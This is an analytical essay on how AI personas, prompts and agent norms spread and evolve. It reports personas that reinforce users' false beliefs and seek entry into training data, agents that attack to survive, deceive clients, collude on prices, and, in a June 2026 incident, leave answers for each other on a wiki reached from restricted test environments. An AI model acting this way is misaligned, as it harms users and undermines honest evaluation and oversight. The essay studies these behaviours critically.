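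Users shared two main kinds of text. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chat. "Spores" are records of one persona that let a user restore it later or move it to another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half produced the right sort of persona, even on GPT-5. Some users also posted the chatbot's writings, hoping they would enter the training data of future models.

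Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next months, and a sudden increase at the start of April. The increase came before the flattering update at the end of that month, so Lopez suspects an update of March 27 caused it. Cases became rarer in August, after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, though new ones still appeared. Lopez thinks most of the relationships harmed the user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but that some were benign and only a minority involved psychosis.

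These observations are useful, but they don't establish that the texts evolved. Lopez searched by hand for people who posted about their personas, so the search missed anyone who kept a persona private. The essay has no count of how many times each text was copied. Lopez also thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, because some users were upset to find other people posting what they had taken for their own discoveries. If GPT-4o tended to talk about spirals whenever somebody asked about its inner life, personas would resemble one another even if nobody had copied anything.

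Heredity would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could use different seeds to start fresh chats on the same model, score each new persona on some trait, such as how often it asks the user to post about it, and regress these scores on those of the personas the seeds came from. A slope near 1 would mean that the text passes the trait on, while a slope near 0 would mean that the seeds only trigger something the model does anyway. Chats started with ordinary mystical writing would be a good control, since Lopez found that such personas are relatively easy to elicit deliberately from almost any model.

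Counting copies requires a dated collection of near-identical texts. As a precedent, *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014) studied how Facebook users copied and edited one another's posts. It found that people sometimes fused two posts into a new one that became popular, so a text may have more than one parent. A large number of copies could still reflect a busy forum or a lucky link rather than selection. *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures* (2021) shows how to separate selection from chance in a simulation of agents that exchange messages. Normally, agents whose messages got more attention were more likely to be promoted. When the researchers replaced this rule with a random choice, far fewer copies circulated.

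Evidence for cumulative selection would also have to show that later texts spread better than their own ancestors among the same readers and on the same model. Cumulative selection may not have had time to occur. Weekly copying would have allowed about 18 generations between the start of April and August 7, 2025, so a text would have needed a 67% advantage per generation to go from 1% to 99% of the population. With daily copying, a 7% advantage per generation would have been enough.

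### Whether "parasite" is the right word

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms its user and that harm accompanies the spread of more personas. Lopez also notes that biological parasites need not intend anything either. One reply to the essay objects that the word leaves out the users' beliefs. People who think they have met a conscious being in distress have an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, though they may be wrong. The reply compares Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and never mentioning what Christians believe.

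Another commenter answered that the texts that spread best will claim the AI is conscious whether or not it is, so the dynamics don't depend on whether the claim is true. This is compatible with the objection, because belief may be the reason people copy a text. If so, belief is part of how selection works, and predicting which texts will spread requires knowing what readers find convincing, which we don't learn by calling the texts parasites.

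Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* tries to derive predictions from the comparison to parasites. Douglas argues that the thing being copied is a pattern of text and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could then be sincerely kind even if the pattern that produces it harms users as it spreads. Biology also suggests that the harm depends on the route of transmission. A pattern that spreads through a long private relationship needs a user who can keep functioning, whereas one that spreads through training data only needs someone to upload it once. Douglas therefore expected distinct strains to develop for different routes, and would count it as evidence against strong selection if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026.

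Douglas's claim concerns texts that people and chatbots copy with changes. A commenter objected that language models don't evolve by natural selection, because training sets their weights and companies copy those weights without errors. This is true of the weights but doesn't address the texts. A stronger objection is that the end of GPT-4o seems to have stopped new cases from forming on a large scale. This suggests that the pattern depended mostly on one model's tendencies, since it should have continued on other models if the texts carried it by themselves.

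### Parasites in Tierra

Parasites evolved in Tierra, a computer simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions whose only function was to copy itself within a block of computer memory, and he set no other goal. Random errors altered some of the copies. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper removed programs, generally the oldest first, although programs that made mistakes moved closer to removal.

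Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared. They lacked the instructions for copying and could reproduce only by using a neighbouring program's, but they reproduced faster because they had less to copy. Ray had allowed programs to run one another's instructions but had not designed these parasites. Some of the longer programs then became resistant to them. Later, "hyper-parasites" appeared, which took over a parasite's processing time to copy themselves.

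This was cumulative selection, since each new type was a modified descendant of earlier programs and prospered because of what the others had become. A lineage can also persist when none of its members last. The reaper eventually removed every program, so lineages survived by copying themselves before removal rather than by resisting it. A persona text could likewise outlast every conversation and model that has used it.

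Tierra does not show that persona texts have evolved in this way. Its programs copied themselves with few errors, and Ray could follow them for many generations. Seeds depend on people to copy them, and both people and chatbots may rewrite them completely.

### Memes in networks of people and language models

The *replicator–mutator equation* shows how much rewriting a meme can withstand. It extends the replicator equation to copies that may differ from their originals. If xᵢ is the share of variant i, fᵢ its fitness and f̄ the average fitness, then

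dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼfⱼQⱼᵢ − f̄xᵢ

Here Qⱼᵢ is the probability that a copy of variant j is variant i. The sum counts all new copies of i, including those made from other variants. If copying is always exact, the equation reduces to the replicator equation.

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) applies a model of this type to memes that circulate among both people and language models. In this version, language models forget memes more slowly than people do, and the chance that one meme changes into another depends on exposure and on how similar the two are.

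A simplified example with two variants shows why accurate copying matters. Suppose a text leaves 1 + s copies for every copy its rival leaves, but a fraction u of its copies lose the feature behind its advantage, and the rival never gains that feature. The text survives only if (1 + s)(1 − u) is greater than 1. With a 50% advantage and a loss rate of 20%, it settles at 40% of the population. If the loss rate is 40%, it disappears despite its advantage. A text that chatbots rewrite heavily at each step could therefore fail to evolve even if readers strongly prefer it.

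Slow forgetting has the opposite effect. If each person who carries a meme passes it to 0.3 new people per week, and 40% of carriers forget it each week, the number of carriers shrinks by 10% a week. If only 10% forget it, the number grows by 20%. Saved chats and model weights could slow forgetting enough to spread a meme that people alone would soon drop.

Personas don't lose their effect on language models at a steady rate. A persona that works only on GPT-4o loses almost none of its effect until OpenAI shuts the model down, and then loses all of it. The retirement should therefore have favoured persona texts that work on several models. Anyone with a dated collection of these texts could test this by running those from before and after August 2025 on other companies' models.

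### Agents that act to survive

In the cases so far, variants lasted because of what users, developers or the reaper did, but an agent might also act to keep itself running. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, August 2025) looked for this behaviour in a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that gather food on a grid. Agents built on eight language models could move, collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included the rule that agents would die if their energy ran out, but it did not give them a goal of surviving.

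In one test, two agents with little energy stood next to each other without food. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83% of trials and those built on the two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure from the north. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe. When the path crossed poison that the prompt called deadly, GPT-4o and three smaller models each complied in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied.

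Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to survival-oriented reasoning in the human writing that the models learned from. That is plausible, but "instinct" is too strong for results that depend so much on the model and the prompt's wording. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. The published averages imply six trials per condition, so attacks fell from five to one, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. The researchers also suggest that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Avoiding the poison may sometimes have been sensible, because even the models that always complied got less than half as far north as they did, or nearly did, on the safe path.

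The experiment tested how an agent responds when it reads that it may die. It did not test selection. Every agent in a given condition had the same system prompt, so agents that reproduced more could not make a more survival-minded prompt common. GPT-4o reacted to the warning within a single trial, without the bankruptcies that changed the token market. An experimenter could study both processes by giving the Sugarscape agents different prompts that their offspring inherit with small changes, and by leaving any mention of death out of the prompts in some runs. If agents in those runs still became better at staying alive over the generations, selection would be the likely cause.

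## Selection for resource capture

Agents can also spread because they take more of something that others need. Suppose many people's assistants share an online service that slows down when it gets too many requests. An assistant that sends requests constantly gets more done than one that holds back, so other users copy its model and instructions. Soon the service is slow for everyone, including the first users of the aggressive assistant.

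The copying in this example is *payoff-based imitation*, in which people compare their results with someone else's and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using strategies that language models had written for three games. When 64 agents shared a resource, the users earned a small part of what they could have, but they did much better when four agents shared it.

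### Earning more than the neighbours

In one of the games, users share a stock that regrows, such as a forest. With four users, the stock starts at its maximum of 16 units. In each round, a light user takes an eighth of the current stock and a heavy user takes a quarter. If all four are light users, half the stock remains and grows back to 16 before the next round. Heavier use leaves less stock to regrow from. The table shows what the game's rules imply over 20 rounds if nobody changes their behaviour.

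| Heavy users in the group | Each heavy user earns | Each light user earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 |
| 1 | 46 | 23 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | – |

In every mixed group, a heavy user earns twice as much as a light one. If users copy the best earner in their own group, heavy use spreads until everyone earns 4 instead of 40.

Some of this copying isn't in the copier's interest. In a group with one heavy user, the heavy user earns 46 and a light user earns 23. A light user who compares these earnings without working out the consequences will copy the heavy user, and will then earn only 12.

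### A population of 512 users

In the other two games, players decide whether to contribute to the group. In the public goods game, each player has one unit per round to keep or contribute. The contributions double, and all players share the total equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the players each give up one unit to prevent a disaster. Otherwise, nobody receives them.

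Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for each game and turn them into short programs. In half the prompts, the researchers asked for a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and in the other half they asked for a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". This produced 512 programs for each combination of model, instruction and game, or 9,216 in total.

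Each of 512 simulated users had one of the three models and one of the two instructions. In every generation, they played at least four games of 20 rounds in randomly formed groups of either 4 or 64. Each user i then looked at one other user j, chosen at random, and copied that user's model and instruction with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

Here πᵢ and πⱼ are the two users' payoffs and β is the strength of selection. A user who copied another got a random program written by the same model under the same kind of instruction, rather than the other user's own program, because people seldom know exactly what their assistant does. A user's model and instruction also each had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. The researchers ran every version 100 times, for 2,000 generations each time, and averaged the last 100 generations.

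The table gives the users' total earnings on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest possible (100%), and the share of users who ended up with a collective instruction.

| Game | Earnings, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
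| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The population's 23% in the collective risk game is about as bad as the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. A group with no contributors still scores above the minimum, because the total is lowest when the group falls one contributor short and many people have contributed for nothing.

When groups were large, selfish GPT set-ups came to make up more than 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. The most typical selfish GPT program for the public goods game keeps its unit in the first round and contributes only after at least half of the other players have contributed twice in a row, so a group made up only of its copies never contributes. Gemini's selfish programs were much more likely to contribute in the first round, and groups made up entirely of them still did fairly well.

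The simulation shows how an instruction to be selfish can spread until most users have it, with a result that none of them asked for. It does not show selfishness arising without instructions, because the researchers told half the agents to be selfish.

### The strength of selection

Willis and colleagues scaled the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and set β to 1, a standard choice in such models that they did not estimate from how people choose software. These settings make copying quite haphazard, since users with equal payoffs copy each other half the time and the largest possible payoff gap raises the probability only to 73%.

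Ordinary payoff gaps affect switching even less. In the public goods game with groups of 64, a user who always contributes has about a 58% chance of switching after meeting one who never does, and the opposite switch has about a 42% chance. But this bias is equivalent to a selection coefficient of about 0.16, which would take free-riding from 1% to 99% of the population in under 60 generations. Over 2,000 generations, even a weak preference for higher payoffs can transform the population. That would take 38 years if users reconsidered their set-up once a week. The researchers say they wanted to find where imitation leads, not how soon.

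They also tried other values of β. When β was 0.25, the largest gap gave a 56% chance of copying, and groups of 64 earned 19%, 26% and 24% of the possible range in the three games. When β was 4, the largest gap gave a 98% chance, and those groups earned 1%, 24% and 8%. Large groups did badly throughout, though how badly depended on β in every game except the collective risk game.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that scaling up every payoff by the same factor also strengthens selection in models of this kind. When payoffs are tiny, four standard strategies coexist almost as they would under random drift. As payoffs grow, the strategy of never cooperating takes over nearly the whole population.

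### Selection between groups

Willis and colleagues think small groups did better in two of the games because of *selection between groups*. Selfish users may earn more than collective users within each mixed group, but groups with many collective users earn more than groups with few. If the difference between groups is large enough, the average collective user earns more than the average selfish one.

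This can happen with the shared stock. Suppose half of all users are heavy users and groups of four form at random. Heavy users earn twice as much as light users in every mixed group, but across the whole population the average light user earns 16 and the average heavy user only 13. A light user's group contains 1.5 heavy users on average, while a heavy user's group contains 2.5, because users count towards their own group. In a group of four, one extra heavy user greatly damages the stock. In groups of 64, the averages are 31.5 and 32.5, so the extra heavy user makes little difference to the stock, and heavy users keep almost all of their two-to-one advantage.

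This explanation works less well for the public goods game. A contributor gives up one unit and gets back 2/n of it in a group of n people, so they lose 0.5 units overall in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Selection between groups therefore weakens the advantage of free-riding in small groups but can't reverse it, at least among players who always do the same thing. But the programs did respond to one another. If a program stops contributing when others do, it noticeably punishes a free-rider in a group of four, where it is one of only three other players.

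Random changes also kept the collective instruction in use. If payoffs had no influence, these changes would leave half the users with a collective instruction on average. The shares in groups of four, 40% and 56%, are not far from half, so selection for or against the instruction was probably weak. When β was 4, the shares fell to 18% in the public goods game and 12% in the shared stock game.

Earnings from the shared stock nevertheless rose to 94% under that stronger selection. By then, 87% of users had Gemini with a selfish instruction, and Gemini's selfish programs used the stock carefully in small groups. Users could do well even when nearly all of them had adopted a selfish instruction, because the result depended heavily on how the model interpreted "selfish".

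### Who compares themselves with whom

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of agents sharing a resource at six and varied the number of agents that a user might copy. It used another version of the collective risk game, in which each player starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, the players may lose everything they have kept. Five models played the game themselves instead of writing programs to play it, and the researchers then calculated which model imitation would favour.

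When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least compared with its partners. Within one group, whoever contributes less always has more left, even if the group fails. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups of the models that imitation favoured reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. With a population of 30, imitation at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. The favoured model changed once the population had seven or eight members. People who compare themselves only with those who share their resource may therefore copy worse behaviour than people who compare themselves with a wider population.

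Qwen3-235B's advantage doesn't seem to have come from a plan. It typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, and it skipped the last contribution equally often whether or not the group needed it. Selection would still favour this habit in a small population.

Huynh and colleagues also set β to 1 but did not scale the payoffs, so a payoff gap of only 5 units gives a 99% chance of copying. Their results did not hold under weak selection, or when they removed one of the candidate models. They cite an experiment by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues on evolving prompts, whose results are consistent with the argument about groups. Prompts evolved through selection among individuals ended in defection, while those evolved through selection among groups stayed cooperative.

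### Cases where cooperation spreads

Payoff-based imitation does not always favour taking more. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for 1,000-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In simulated populations of 12 that started with equal numbers of each type, aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

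This seems to conflict with the results for groups of 64, as Zúñiga Bolívar notes. The difference is likely because a player in a two-person game can punish a partner without hurting anyone else, while a player who stops contributing to a large group hurts all its members. The cooperative result also weakened when two thirds of the agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong at random. Aggressive agents then took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance, so selection no longer protected cooperation much.

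Communication can also promote cooperation, but agents in the Willis simulation could not talk to one another. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) applied the replicator equation to three personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that selection moved the population towards benevolent cooperators when the agents could communicate. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents passed on altered copies of their prompts for 100 generations. Cooperation lasted, but its stability depended on which agents could interact.

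### The donor game

The donation game mentioned earlier comes from *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), in which cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o. Twelve agents each started with 10 units. In each round, half of them could give some of their units to a partner, who received twice the amount. No two agents met twice, so a generous agent could benefit only if others rewarded its reputation. Donors saw what the recipient had given in its previous turn, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

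After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. Each model had five runs of ten generations. GPT-4o's agents became poorer from generation to generation in all five runs, while Claude's failed to build cooperation in two. In those two runs, Claude's first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its units, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs, so a small early difference may have determined the outcome.

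These changes could have come from selection or from copying bias. New agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read in the most successful Claude run, and often less generous in the most successful GPT-4o run, which suggests a copying bias in both. There are also signs of selection, which favoured more generous agents in six generations of the Claude run but only two of the GPT-4o run.

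Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Pilgrim and colleagues added the neutral condition to their simulated market for this reason. The donor game would need one too, with survivors picked at random. The agents in the donor game also knew that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for it.

### Agents that revise their own strategies

Some experiments that mention evolution have no evolving population. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents competed for a contract by describing their services to a client, which could not check their claims. Each agent had a private list of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client, and another copy of GPT-4o compared the agents' statements with the lists. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

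The rewriting made agents much more successful. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5 went from winning 6% of its bids to winning 48%, and the other five models rose to between 20% and 44%. Deception was already common, and it also increased. Agents said at least one false thing in 84% to 94% of sessions before the rewriting and in 90% to 98% afterwards. The share of GPT-5's turns that contained something deceptive rose from 64% to 78%.

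Agents that had revised their strategies to be more deceptive also did well in new situations. In nine scenarios they had not seen, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max won every bid with these strategies, while Qwen won 67% with a strategy it had revised to be honest. If users copied winning agents, a strategy that works almost anywhere would have an advantage.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as "evolutionarily stable", which means that once nearly every agent uses it, a rare alternative does worse and cannot spread. Testing this would require a population of deceptive agents, a few honest ones, and a rule that gives the winners more copies. The experiment did not copy winning agents. It had one agent rewrite its instructions once, which shows only what that agent learns. The result might also change if clients remembered past lies, which they did not in this experiment.

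Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, also studied revision. Two agents running on GPT-5.2 set prices for competing products. They could see each other's prices but could not communicate. Both followed the same written advice, and after each round of the experiment a language model read the sales records and improved the advice. There were three revisions, based on four simulated markets, with each agent making 30 pricing decisions per market.

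Total profits did not change significantly. Prices became steadier, and by the last round each agent's profit was closer to what it would have been if a single company had owned both products (p = 0.03). The revised advice was to avoid ties and keep a stable discount to the competitor's price, raising one's own price when it rose. Pricing this way makes it easier for two sellers to keep prices high without an agreement. The agents were already charging more than they would in a competitive market before any revision. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) had also found prices above the competitive level with ordinary instructions.

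The aim was explicit in this case. Each agent had instructions to maximise its user's profit, and the model that revised the advice was supposed to raise the two sellers' combined profit. Only one variant existed at a time, so the whole change falls under the transmission term of the Price equation.

Selection among rival pricing agents might even help customers. An agent that slightly undercuts its competitor will often earn more than the competitor, even if both earn less than before. Sellers who copied the more profitable of two rivals would then spread price-cutting, for the same reason that heavy use spreads in the forest example. The money sellers lost this way would stay with their customers.

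Real agents may both copy and revise. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares the two in a game with a shared resource. Simple rule-based agents copied the settings of higher earners, with small random changes. Language-model agents proposed norms in words, learned from others' outcomes and voted on which norm to adopt. The norms they adopt therefore also depend on the model's tendencies and the wording of its prompt, as in the donor game.

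### Evidence outside simulations

AI systems have already overused shared resources. Willis and colleagues cite crawlers, programs that were downloading web pages as training data for language models. In March 2025, the code-hosting site SourceHut reported that such crawlers were still overloading it. They sent so many requests that the effect resembled a deliberate attack, and some small sites went down. This is evidence of resource capture but not of selection for it, because every company that wanted training data had its own reason to download quickly, whether or not it had copied anyone.

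Some evidence suggests that people imitate higher earners. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, participants played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Those who could see their neighbours' earnings were more likely to switch to a neighbour's choice if that neighbour had earned more. However, an earlier experiment had found no such imitation, and showing people the earnings did not change overall cooperation. The researchers also caution that participants may have been reacting emotionally to the earnings gap.

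Nobody seems to have shown that people copy aggressive agents more often than restrained ones in real use. Willis and colleagues assume that users tell one another how well their assistants are doing and switch freely. They leave out brand loyalty and switching costs. Real users may know only that an assistant is popular or, as with the Karpathy file, that it has a famous name attached.

A good test would need records of which set-ups people adopted, whom they got them from, and how much of a shared resource each set-up used. Public collections of skills already provide part of the adoption record. Researchers could run several versions of a web-scraping skill on the same job, count the requests each one sends, and check whether the versions that send more requests gain more copies over the following months. Heavy use could still be a hitchhiking trait. For example, those versions may also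 be more thorough, and people may copy them for that reason. To rule this out, the versions would have to differ only in how many requests they send.

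## How norms and protocols spread among agents

In the forest example, heavy use spread because a heavy user always earned more than the light users in the same group. But a norm can also spread without any advantage of its own. When agents do better by behaving alike, each one gains by doing what most of the others already do, even if they would all be better off if they all followed a different norm.

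### A game with two norms

Suppose agents work in random pairs and write their messages in either a wordy format or a concise one. If both use the wordy format, they earn 100 units each. If both use the concise one, they earn 160 each, because they pay for less text. If their formats differ, the agents misunderstand each other and each loses 50. Let p be the share of agents that use the wordy format. On average, a wordy agent earns 100p − 50(1 − p), or 150p − 50, and a concise agent earns 160(1 − p) − 50p, or 160 − 210p.

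| Share using the wordy format | A wordy agent earns | A concise agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −20 | 118 |
| 50% | 25 | 55 |
| 58.3% | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 70% | 55 | 13 |
| 90% | 85 | −29 |

Agents earn the same on average with either format when 58.3% of them use the wordy one. This share is the *tipping point*. If users copy the agents that earn more, a population that starts above it becomes entirely wordy, and one that starts below it becomes entirely concise. A population that starts with 60% wordy agents therefore ends up earning 100 per agent. That is more than the average of under 40 it earned at the start, but less than the 160 it would have earned if every agent had become concise. No agent can then earn more by switching alone, because a single concise agent would lose 50 in every exchange.

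Here the selection coefficient changes sign at the tipping point, whereas it was constant in the earlier examples of spreading prompts. A format can therefore have an advantage simply because it is common. A better format that starts as a single copy will almost certainly die out in a large population unless enough agents adopt it together.

### Lock-in of protocols

Choosing a protocol is an example of this game, since a message format is useful only if other agents can read it. Once most software uses one format, a better one may fail because no developer wants to be the first to switch, an effect economists call *lock-in*.

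Developers can adopt a format quickly, as they did with skill files. Fast adoption doesn't show that they are locked in, because they would also quickly adopt a format that was simply good. Better evidence would be developers staying with the format after a clearly superior one appeared, and giving compatibility as their reason.

Translation makes lock-in weaker. If two agents earn a and b when they match on the first or second format, and c when they don't match, the tipping point is

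p* = (b − c) / (a + b − 2c)

Suppose a converter lets mismatched agents earn 90 each instead of losing 50. The concise format can then take over once 12.5% of agents use it, compared with about 42% before. If mismatched agents earn more than 100, there is no tipping point, and the concise format can spread from a single copy.

Language models are good at converting text, and people can also convert it by hand, as Cursor users did with the Karpathy rules. Lock-in therefore seems less likely for written instructions than for payment or permission protocols, where software has to reject anything that doesn't match exactly.

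### Conventions that no single agent prefers

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied what happens when no option is better than another. In its naming game, two agents chosen at random from a group of 24 each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions, but its prompt did not mention a wider group.

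The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the whole group came to use the same letter, and with all but Llama 2 it did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose from 26 letters.

Some letters won much more often than others, although all of them earned the same points. This was partly because individual agents had preferences. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, for example, they overwhelmingly started with A. But groups also developed a bias that single agents did not have. With no history, Llama 3.1 picked M over Q in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is indistinguishable from chance. By their third interaction, agents picked M 56% of the time, and the groups went on to favour M.

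This bias came from how the model reacted to a record of failures. An agent that had failed to match first with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, but an agent that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Testing the model without a history would have missed this difference. The scoring treated both letters equally, so usefulness does not explain why M won.

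Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding a committed minority of agents that always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed ranged from 2% of the group with Llama 3, or about one agent in 48, to 67% with Llama 2. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker convention without outside pressure. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

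The two-norm game would put the tipping point at half the population if both norms had equal payoffs, so it is a poor guide to these thresholds. One likely reason is that real agents don't respond to average payoffs. They remember only a few interactions, and a short run of failures can make them switch.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of group size in a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They measured the probability that each of four models would choose one word over another after every possible recent history, and used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run directly. Interaction sometimes strengthened an individual preference and sometimes reversed it. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent tended to pick "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".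 For "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical individual tendencies, yet groups converged on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

Larger groups were more predictable, for the same reason that drift matters less in large populations. Above a certain size, every group that agreed on a word chose the same one. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A pilot with a few dozen agents could therefore settle on a different convention from the full deployment, even with the same model and prompt.

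### Opinions that outlast their supporters

Agents also follow majorities when they have no points to gain. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked one agent from a group, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked which of two opinions it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion mostly followed the formula

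P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.25. When the other agents are evenly split, an agent picks the first opinion 73% of the time. When 90% of them hold the second opinion, it picks the first only 10% of the time, so the group can stay at 90% for the second opinion even though each member individually leans toward the first. If the share of agents starting with the second opinion is below the tipping point of about 79%, the group tends to move to the first.

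Such a trapped state was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and for about 30% with a ChatGPT model. In one test, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary Gemma agents that had favoured gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. The ordinary agents switched to favouring classification by biological sex and kept that position after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect, because the model's own leaning was too strong.

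De Marzo and colleagues warn that small numbers of hostile agents could permanently shift a group's opinion, but the stubborn agents in their main example made up 41% of the combined group. The paper also uses "misaligned" narrowly, to describe a group that ends up with a different opinion from the one it would reach if it started evenly split, whether or not that opinion is worse for people.

### Rule-breaking that spreads

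*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used a coordination game to study how agents abandon behaviour they learned in training. Eight agents built on Qwen3-8B decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. The capital of agents that did not collude stayed the same. After each round, every agent saw what all the others had done and the result.

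When success required four colluders, 77% of untrained agents colluded initially. Two kinds of training against collusion reduced this initial rate to 57% and 36%, but the rates rose again over the following rounds. They also rose when two colluders were enough. When success required six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to almost zero.

A tipping point explains this pattern well. Suppose an agent expects each of the other seven to collude with probability q. If collusion needs four agents to succeed, joining is worthwhile on average when the chance that at least three others join is above 50%, which requires a q of about 36%. If it needs two, six or eight agents, the required q is about 9%, 64% or 91%. The stronger training therefore left the agents almost exactly at the tipping point for four. If training had pushed collusion well below this level, the effect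 might have lasted, at least while no attempt to collude happened to succeed.

Han and colleagues attribute the spread to imitation, and one run fits that explanation. Five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third, and some of those that switched mentioned the earlier result in their reasoning. But the shared history contained payoffs as well as choices, so agents may have worked out that colluding would bring a higher payoff. Showing them only the choices would help to separate the two explanations. "Collusion" also covers fairly harmless behaviour here. In this run, it meant sharing information, which the cautious agents thought it safer to keep to themselves.

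### Adjusting to a history and passing on a norm

The same paper also tested a single agent, so nothing could spread between agents. A model trained to use a coding tool for hard maths problems first solved easy problems without it, and the record of these successes stayed in its prompt. After the longest series of easy problems, its tool use on hard problems fell from 57% to 17% and its accuracy from 59% to 45%. The weights did not change, so deleting the record should restore the old behaviour.

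The colluding agents may have changed in much the same way, except that they shared a record. Their weights and standing instructions stayed the same and no new agents joined, so the experiment can't show that a norm passes from one generation to the next. The naming game comes closer because agents adopt their partners' letters, but its membership didn't change either.

A stricter test would replace the agents one by one until none of the original members remained. If the newcomers still followed the norm, they would have learned it from messages or shared text. The norm would have to be one the model rarely adopts by itself, since otherwise every newcomer might reinvent it.

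Something close to this test happened by accident in June 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating found that a small public wiki accepted edits from inside their restricted test environments, and they used it to leave each other answers. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing from earlier runs. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed what 1,201 accounts wrote and what each could have seen before writing.

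The agents had to invent usernames, and they mostly assembled them from words in recent ones. If 20% of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too. A simple model reproduced how often each word occurred. In the model, newcomers copy words at random from recent names and invent a new word 7% of the time. No word has an advantage over another in the model, so the rise of "Scout" looks like drift.

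Agents tended to write on pages that appeared often in the list of recent edits. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier authors, those with ten entries in the list were about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as those with one. The number of earlier authors made much less difference. The list itself therefore selected among pages, favouring recently edited ones whether or not they were useful.

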